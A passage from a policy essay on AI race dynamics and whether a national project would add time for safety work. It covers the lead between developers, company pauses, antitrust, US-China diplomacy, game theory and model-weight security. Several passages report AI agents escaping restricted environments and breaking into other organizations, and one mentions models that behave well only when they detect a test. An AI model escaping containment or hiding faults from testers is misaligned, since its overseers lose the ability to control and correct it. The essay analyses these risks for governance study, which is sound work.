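| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
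| CAISI's tests in five fields, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how quickly impressions of the gap can change. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that the Chinese model had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding. Five days later, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the exercise on the company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In tests on 41 software vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 may be close to the frontier in one skill and well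 behind in another, and a fault that matters for loss of control could depend on either skill.

Release dates add a further distortion. Companies publish models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the model just below, measure it from the model just above, or compare smooth trend lines fitted to the scores. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. It ranked above GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and below Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, so a lag of either five or eight months is defensible.

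Public tests may also overstate the performance of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap with closed models by almost a factor of two. But the private tests often run open models through outside hosting services, whose technical errors can make those models look worse than they are.

These figures don't measure the lead that matters for a merger, because they compare released models and the most dangerous system may be unreleased. The lag of open-weight models is also a poor guide to how far behind a Chinese company is if it keeps its best model private. Followers learn partly by copying the leader, for instance by training on its models' answers. If the leader stopped releasing models, followers would have less to copy and might take longer to catch up than they have in the past.

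As a rough estimate, if the domestic gap is seven weeks and the foreign gap is four to eight months, a merger could add about two and a half to six and a half months. That is a lot for a company that now has less than two, but a merger alone would still leave it well short of the one to three years that Greenblatt's Plan B assumes.

### What companies do with their time now

Anthropic's rules on pausing now resemble the gap calculation. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles increasingly dangerous models, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that follows such a rule will pause only when it is well ahead, and the gaps between American companies suggest that this may be rare.

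The companies nevertheless stopped some of their work several times in the following summer:

- OpenAI paused after the July attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that it had halted frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The halt to training that prepares its latest models for release lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
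- Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations, and had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
- OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length, which puts the start at about 20 September.

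The September pause was close to a full safety cycle. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found escape routes the company hadn't known about. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training. A cycle for this kind of fault, a weakness in a model's containment, can therefore take as little as 11 days. A fault in the model's own goals could take much longer to diagnose, and repairing it might require retraining.

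These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but they were short. Eleven days is less than a quarter of the median time at the top of Epoch's index, and two weeks is a little over a quarter. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI would have stopped for longer without rivals or had finished the repairs it thought necessary. All three pauses also followed incidents, so they are poor evidence about whether a company would stop over a warning sign that only its own researchers could see.

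### Whether one project would stop racing

Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, partly because teams inside a single project can compete for computing power, promotion and the chance to have their design chosen. American nuclear weapons research stayed under government control after the Second World War, yet in 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. A project director can at least order both teams to stop, an authority no company has over its competitors.

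Competition also rewards some safety work. Forethought points out that companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to appear more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference, which is hard. A business customer will notice if a coding assistant deletes its files, and will probably switch providers, but it can't easily tell that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Competition is therefore likely to reward fixing visible faults more than working on the hidden ones that matter most for loss of control.

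A merger would remove the rivals' scrutiny and so lower p, the chance of catching a fault in each cycle. It could also reduce the variety of audit methods. If three companies audit their models differently, one may discover a method that the other two lack, and they can adopt it if the company publishes. A single project might settle on one method early and miss everything that method can't detect. It could partly avoid this loss by funding separate audit teams that don't share tools, much as the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once, as well as a separate route through plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. But it would have to protect those teams from budget cuts, whereas separate companies keep their own methods without anyone planning it.

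Forethought also expects a centralized project to be more bureaucratic. The effect on safety depends on which work the bureaucracy delays. Slow approval of new training runs would leave more time for testing, but slow approval of repairs and experiments would increase c, the length of a cycle. If everything slows down equally, the project completes fewer cycles before its foreign rival catches up.

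Pooled computing power pushes in the opposite direction, because today's leading companies each train on only part of the country's AI chips. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that consolidation alone would give a national project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project, and would probably bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Spending on the scale of the Apollo programme, as a share of the economy, could bring it forward by about two years.

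The larger estimate assumes investment of up to $244 billion a year, about 0.8% of American GDP, the same share NASA received at the peak of Apollo. By the end of 2027, this would allow a single training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this by giving the project priority for power equipment and concentrating planned gas generation near one site.

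Berg and Ho note that the assumed spending is in line with what American companies were already on course to spend on AI chips, so much of the speed-up comes from putting the chips under one organization. Doing so would take many chips away from serving customers and running other companies' experiments. The estimate also assumes ample political support and leaves out some practical obstacles. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and developers usually have to run a series of smaller trials before a very large run, which takes time even with extra chips.

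Whether this speed-up would help safety depends on how the project uses it. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and a Chinese developer in 30, but a merged project with pooled chips would reach it in 12. If the project stops there, it has 18 months before the Chinese developer catches up, instead of six, and can spend them studying a system close to the dangerous ones. Greenblatt and Forethought think such months are the most valuable. If the project does not stop, it reaches the dangerous level a year earlier, leaving less time for safety work than if the companies had stayed separate. The example assumes China does not speed up in response.

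Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. Forethought also doubts that a merger would reduce the risk of AI takeover very much, partly because it thinks it fairly feasible for governments to regulate the worst effects of racing between companies. The case for a merger is stronger if that regulation is likely to fail.

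### Slowing the companies together

A rule that binds every domestic company can let the leading company pause for safety without losing its lead, even if the companies aren't merged. Suppose the law requires any developer whose system reaches a certain level of capability to stop for four months and pass a set of tests. Company A reaches that level first and stops. Company B, three months behind, reaches it while A is still testing and has to stop too. When A resumes a month later, it is still three months ahead of B, even though it paused for longer than its lead.

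In the best case, this achieves what a merger would. The foreign gap still sets the limit, but the companies keep their separate teams and methods and still have reasons to expose each other's faults. Forethought suggests one version, in which a central body would have to approve the training of significantly more capable systems. It is hard to choose the capability level and the tests when nobody knows where the danger begins. A poorly designed rule could use up staff time on paperwork while the dangerous fault went unnoticed, which would lengthen c without changing p.

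Some other rules could shorten the lead. To prevent one company from gaining overwhelming power, Forethought proposes that the leader might have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. With a smaller lead, the company could not pause for as long, unless a common rule made its competitors stop too.

The companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to delay their products can look like one. There is some reason to be suspicious of such promises, since in 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, in a case that ended in a settlement. Any legal permission for AI companies to coordinate delays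 would therefore have to apply to more capable systems but not to safety tools.

Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the government could use the Defense Production Act's protection for voluntary agreements. Any of these would cost far less than buying the companies. But companies would not have to coordinate, and one that expects to gain from a rival's pause may refuse to join, or may leave early.

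In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate as well. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

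Like the auditors under the White House Accord, these evaluators would not add any time to correct safety mistakes. Only coordination would, and it requires nearly every company close to the frontier to take part. Based on scores from spring 2026, if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had stopped and Meta had continued at the frontier's usual pace, Meta would have matched OpenAI's model in less than four months.

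Neither a compulsory merger nor a binding rule would leave any domestic company free to opt out, so the merger's remaining advantage is easier enforcement. The head of a single project can find out fairly easily whether training has stopped, while a regulator has to check several companies, each of which could profit from an undetected training run.

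## How rival states are likely to respond

Once the domestic race is over, the project's lead over the nearest foreign developer limits T, and a rival state can change that lead. It can speed up, pool its own companies' chips, steal the model weights, sabotage the leader's data centres, threaten war or negotiate.

In the earlier invented example, a merger left the leader six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. Suppose the leader now stops capability work to correct a fault, and each monthly attempt again has a 0.3 chance of success.

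| What the rival does | Months left for safety work | Fault survives |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at its usual pace | 6 | 12% |
| Works 50% faster | 4 | 24% |
| Interrupts the leader's work for two months by sabotage | 4 | 24% |
| Steals the weights after three months | 3 | 34% |
| Agrees to stop as well, for a year | 12 | 1% |

The row on theft assumes the rival can run the stolen model immediately. A state project could make any of these responses more likely, so the project's value depends heavily on which one it provokes.

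### Whether a bigger lead would calm the race

The optimistic argument is that a country far ahead has less reason to hurry. Forethought says that, somewhat paradoxically, the United States may race less later if it speeds up its AI development early, because its lead would let it slow down. A merged project would get that early speed by pooling chips.

China could respond by centralizing too, and it might do so faster and more efficiently than the United States. In that case the American lead would stay the same or shrink. China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It might try harder to steal the model weights, and start before the project had finished building its defences. Forethought thinks centralization would probably intensify the race between the two countries, but it is very unsure of the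 overall effect.

Congress would have to vote on the money for a large American project, so China would hear about it before pooling chips had extended the American lead. The Soviet Union had a small atomic bomb programme during the Second World War, and its spies learned a good deal about the American one. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test followed four years later. This suggests that a rival may react more to a demonstrated success than to a project's existence, but unlike the Manhattan Project, an AI project on that scale would not be secret.

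### The Manhattan Trap

Some critics think a race between states defeats its own purpose. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race and ask what follows from them.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it a decisive military advantage over every state without it. This would require AI to improve very suddenly, because other states could match or interrupt gradual progress. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not defenseless. The second assumption is that states understand all this and act rationally to survive.

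If both assumptions hold, the first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finishes. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the conflict stays limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the leader to avoid this danger, and reject each:

- The rival might not realize how important superintelligence is. But then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no need to race either.
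- The leader might hide its progress. They think this is unlikely to work, because a rival could watch the project's construction, energy use, suppliers and staff.
- The rival might expect to win the race itself. It would only expect this in a very close race, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

The threat of spying makes the problem worse. If the rival can steal the project's research and weights, the leader loses its lead. But if the project prevents all spying, the rival cannot hope to keep up and has more reason to attack. Very strict security might also concentrate the work at a few sites, which would be easier to destroy.

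The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman think the sudden improvement needed for a decisive advantage would also make this loss more likely, since methods for controlling one system might fail on a much stronger one, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. A race would divert people and computing power from developing those methods.

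The third danger arises if the project succeeds. Whoever controlled the system would have as large an advantage over other Americans as over foreign states, and could more easily carry out a coup. Katzke and Futerman doubt that existing checks and balances could restrain so much power, especially if the project had worked quickly and in secret.

A rival that steals some research but stays a few months behind may not feel desperate enough to attack. States have also tolerated considerable danger from each other's weapons programmes. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it. Israel and the United States did bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If China attacked an American AI project, it would risk nuclear retaliation to prevent something that might not happen. Theft or a faster Chinese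 programme is therefore more likely than a military strike, at least until the danger looks immediate.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would most like both to hold back but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Both racing and both holding back are then stable outcomes. People who support racing often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other player does.

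They illustrate this with a table of payoffs. It gives 10,10 if both players cooperate and 1,1 if both defect. If the player in the row cooperates and the player in the column defects, it gives 2,0, and in the opposite case it gives 0,2. Game theorists normally put the row player's number first. Read that way, a state would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, and there would be no dilemma. The numbers fit the argument only if the column player's number comes first, which gives each state these payoffs:

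| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let r be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10r on average, and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r). Holding back is therefore better when

r > 1/9

A state could hold back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate how likely cheating could be before holding back stopped being worthwhile, but they conclude from the large difference between the two stable outcomes that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

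The low threshold depends on the chosen payoffs. Let G be what a state gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival holds back, and let L be what it loses by holding back instead of racing when its rival races. The threshold is L / (L + G).

| Payoffs | G | L | Holding back pays if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
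| Holding back alone is worth −9 instead of 0 | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| Both changes | 1 | 10 | 91% |

If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The second change is hard to dismiss, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states consider being at a rival's mercy the worst possible outcome, as bad as human extinction, so L is small only if a race would be nearly as bad. The case for holding back therefore depends on whether leaders believe that a race would probably end in war or loss of control, and many do not.

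Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it considers equally bad whether or not China can control it. A state concerned with its own survival would build the system and accept the 10% risk, even though losing control would threaten everyone.

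An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese system to below 10% would reverse the decision. So would a separate risk of more than about 11% that building the system would lead to a ruinous war. The example omits that risk, although it is the first danger in the argument. Awkwardly, safety work that cut the 10% risk to 5% would give the state more reason to build.

### Inspection and its cost to security

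Leaders who want to hold back still need to know whether the rival is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why this is hard to verify. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise, but what they learn may also weaken that state's security. States often prefer an arms race to that exposure. Inspection works best when military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not spread throughout the economy.

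AI in general fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to pass them. Satellites could detect the very large data centres it would need, and the state could keep its ordinary military AI elsewhere. They admit that inspection would be harder if developers could train such a system across many sites or with far fewer chips.

Satellites can show rivals that a large data centre exists and is using power, but not whether it is being used to train a new system, answer customers' questions or test an old system for faults. To find out, inspectors would need some access inside. A single state project might make this easier, because each government would have to open one programme to inspection instead of several companies' programmes. Both sides could use this advantage of consolidation if they wanted an agreement.

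An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, rejects this approach. It claims that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules, and because it is behind in foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which most AI products depend. The second reason could equally make China sincere, since a country that expects to lose a race has a good reason to want it stopped. China's motive alone therefore doesn't show whether it would keep its word.

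### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the others through AI. They think the threat of sabotage could keep all states from trying, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying, then secretly damage a training run, openly attack data centres and their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them.

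Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would see it and act before it succeeded. They would rather make the threat of sabotage a more stable deterrent. Under their proposal, states would say in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate, and would build large data centres away from cities so that an attack killed fewer people. Wang had changed his position quickly. In January 2025, as head of the data company Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

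If the threat worked, it might increase safety iteration time, because no state could rush to superintelligence and everyone would have longer to study weaker systems. But the threat depends on each state knowing what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough or wrongly believe one had happened. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that the plan would work, partly because AI progress gives no signal as clear as a nuclear attack.

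A rival might attack a project during a pause for safety, even though the project was doing what its critics had asked. In Greenblatt's roadmap, the leader stops advancing its AI near human level and uses large numbers of AI systems to do safety research. From outside, a data centre doing this could look just like one in the last weeks of a race, and the rival could tell the difference only through inspection or very good intelligence.

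Barnett and Scher's four scenarios are a standoff of this kind, a US national project, lightly regulated private development, and an international halt. They consider four kinds of catastrophe: loss of control, misuse, war, and a lasting bad political order. They say a national project would carry a high risk of loss of control, and that the United States would also have to keep its lead, turn it into a decisive advantage without starting a war, and prevent anyone in charge from seizing power. No one has a record of similar projects against which to check these judgements.

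### What simulated races found

Games can show how people behave under these pressures, but not how often a real race would go the same way. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and drew lessons from them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among different AI technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its research secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, it rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe.

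Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese side, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each then had to roll dice for safety, and one bad roll was enough to ruin the outcome for everyone.

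Governments competed directly in a large minority of games, usually by taking over domestic companies or partnering with them. The facilitators found full nationalization easier for the Chinese team and partnerships easier for the American one. Intervention had some benefits, because companies usually cooperated only when a government made them. However, AI development could provoke a rival state even without state ownership. When both governments stayed mostly out of development, American companies tended to get ahead and often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded violently.

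Many races ended in hurried negotiations, which usually failed. When teams did reach a deal, they often broke it in the last minutes. The best results came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification. The facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, as long as an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

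This evidence has weaknesses. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of many moves and wrote about the lessons. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Nearly half of the sessions took place in Britain, and none of those listed took place in China. In at least 25 of the 43, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Katzke and Futerman cite the game to support their claim that losing states attack, but its rules and players may reflect the same theory of racing. Players who negotiated late, under time pressure, could not settle terms or trust each other's promises. That lesson seems more reliable because it depends less on guesses about Chinese leaders.

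### Whether China has an AGI project

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to strong state support for AI in China, but not to a single national project to build AGI. The Chinese government's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The government's AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 are mainly about using AI, with targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets with systems well below human level.

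Transformer argues that the American story of an AI race with China may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities, and that companies have used the story to win contracts and resist regulation. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) also questions how real the race is. It compares American alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek's model in January 2025 with the reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957.

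Other evidence is less reassuring. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company wants to build AGI, and the Chinese state has close ties to its technology companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. This instruction resembles the controls of a soft nationalization. There could also be a secret project that has left little public evidence.

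The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues, contrary to Transformer, that China is already applying the lessons of the Manhattan Project. But the lessons it names, talent and steady research funding, help a country build AI over decades and are weak evidence of a crash programme.

The United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it feared that Germany was building a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, because his advisers expected it to take three or four years and the army needed the materials and workers. The American project continued and brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier than they would otherwise have arrived. If the United States started an AGI project because it wrongly believed that China was making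 an all-out effort to build AGI, it could prompt China to begin one.

It is harder to judge whether China would respond that way. It has a motive to pool its chips, because it has fewer of them. Yet Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under American licences. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought it was probably many years behind in doing so. If he is right, China could not easily win a sprint by spending more. Stealing model weights would be cheaper and faster, and the Chinese government could tighten its control of the leading companies without announcing a national project. These seem the most likely first responses. An open crash programme seems more likely after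 an American success.

### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Much of this reasoning relies on an analogy with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the first bomb has a clear strategic value, since a country either has one or doesn't, while the value of AI grows continuously. The assumption that AI would give a decisive military advantage requires it to resemble the bomb in this respect. If the paper is right, an AI race has no obvious end point. A leader would have less reason to rush and a rival less reason to attack on a particular day, but both might compete for much longer.

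In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) accepts one part of the nuclear comparison. She points out that a few company heads decide whether to release models that could harm millions of people, much as an American president alone can order a nuclear strike. But voters choose the president and Congress can impeach him, while company heads answer to investors. Gibbons wants regulation that applies to every developer.

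Her other objection is more relevant to a state's lead. Armed forces keep nuclear weapons under guard, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. The July attack on Hugging Face also showed that AI agents can escape on their own, which warheads cannot do. In her War on the Rocks article, she concludes that the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. She suggests delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting systems that improve themselves.

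The historian Adam Tooze, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin in October 2026, objects that the Manhattan Project comparison gives a cleaned-up picture of the present danger. AI grew out of the private search and advertising business, and no government set its original purpose. A state that took over the companies would inherit their products and customers. Rivals could continue to learn from the models if the state kept selling access. Ending sales would cut other countries off from services they depended on, and they might see the project as a threat sooner.

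### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump refusing to put "brakes" on American development. He claimed a lead of at least a year, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months, and said he did not want to open American work to China. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the channel had no starting date and the governments had not explained which incidents would count or what they would tell each other.

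On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

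Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. The Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. The same report notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

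By early December, the two governments had a dialogue and a promised channel, but neither had publicly committed to slowing development. The presidents had planned to meet at the G20 summit in Florida later that month. Sharing test methods could help both countries catch more faults in each cycle, but it would not increase T, because neither side has promised to stop development based on its results.

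The incident channel could matter more if either country had a state project. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company accidentally attacked another company. If agents escaped from a US government project and broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might well think the attack was deliberate. A call through the channel could prevent retaliation, but only if China believed the explanation. A government that had kept its project secret would find it harder to convince anyone.

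### Whether a multinational project would remove the provocation

How rivals respond to a multinational project depends on who joins. A project of the United States and its allies would give Beijing nearly the same reasons for alarm as an American one, since China would still be outside it. The Manhattan Project had British and Canadian partners, which did nothing to reassure the Soviet Union. The partnership also gave spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb designs to Moscow, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists.

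A project that included China could remove the main reason to race, as MAGIC is meant to do. Each member would share in the result and could see what the others were doing. But members would also learn how to build the system, and one of them could leave and continue alone. After Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain used what its scientists had learned on the Manhattan Project to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A ban on outside development would therefore need inspections at least as strict as those required by a treaty without a joint project.

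An offer to include China might look fairer if the AI leader made it before either side was close to human-level systems. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection while only the Americans had the weapon. An AI leader that waited until it had human-level systems to invite China in would face a similar objection.

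Neither government has proposed a joint AGI project. Xi has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* describes a body that would set rules and encourage cooperation. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. An agreement to limit capabilities and inspect the largest data centres would require less of both governments than joint ownership, and each could still choose between one state project and several companies.

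## What secrecy protects and what it costs research

A state project would almost certainly work under secrecy rules. These can add to the time for safety iteration by lengthening T, because a rival that cannot steal the model has to build one. They can also waste that time by lengthening c and lowering p, because fewer people work on each fault and they tell each other less about it.

### Why stolen weights end a lead

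A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a policy research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights may reveal. A six-month lead over the thief disappears the day the copy starts running, and a leader who has paused to fix safety mistakes may not know the lead is gone.

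Stolen know-how takes longer to help a rival. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Such techniques have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year, while the computing power behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these amount to a fifteenfold annual gain. On that measure, a rival that stole a year's worth of techniques but had no extra chips would gain about five months (ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.4 of a year). This rough estimate assumes that the rival has engineers who can use what it stole.

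Techniques also carry over to later models, whereas stolen weights become outdated, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some techniques more valuable than any single model. For a pause of a few months, though, the theft of weights is the more immediate danger.

Weights are also easier to guard than the idea behind a new training method, which someone can pass on in a short conversation. A frontier model fills terabytes of storage, so a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building may stop a thief. A terabyte takes nearly 12 days to copy at one megabyte a second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes a second.

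### RAND's security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal AI model weights and defined five security levels. Each level adds to the measures of the level below it and should stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
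| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
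| SL5 | The strongest states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

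They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings need some access to its weights, so a strict limit could exclude many of the people most likely to find a hidden fault. RAND partly addresses this with the restricted software in the SL3 row, which would let researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights.

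In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a data-centre standard for the highest security level, meant to interfere with productivity as little as possible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nobody has publicly shown that any frontier developer meets the draft standard.

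The 2026 RAND study gives the clearest account of what companies can do without the state. It defines five similar levels for protecting techniques. Companies could reach the first two quickly, and the third resembles what security-conscious defence contractors already do. The top two would probably require partnerships with the national security community, and companies might need government help with some of the measures. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so a project that began in a hurry could not have this protection immediately, whoever owned the project.

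The government can help AI companies without owning them. It already vets contractors' employees and approves their secure buildings, and it could do the same for AI companies.

The companies' security still falls short. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops, which would fail SL2. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In March, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, and in April, unauthorized users reportedly reached the restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Both incidents came from ordinary mistakes that a determined state could also exploit, though neither involved stolen weights.

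### One target or several

Forethought argues that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail. It would also have more money than any one company, and probably the government's best protection. But larger projects have more employees and buildings, so a very large project could give attackers more ways in than several smaller companies would. It would also attract heavier and earlier attacks.

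Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and an attacker has a 20% chance of stealing the weights from each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 49%. Merging the companies into one project would reduce the risk unless the heavier attacks on it raised its own chance of theft above 49%. Merging helps less if the models are unequal, because an attacker who steals the weakest one closes only part of the gap.

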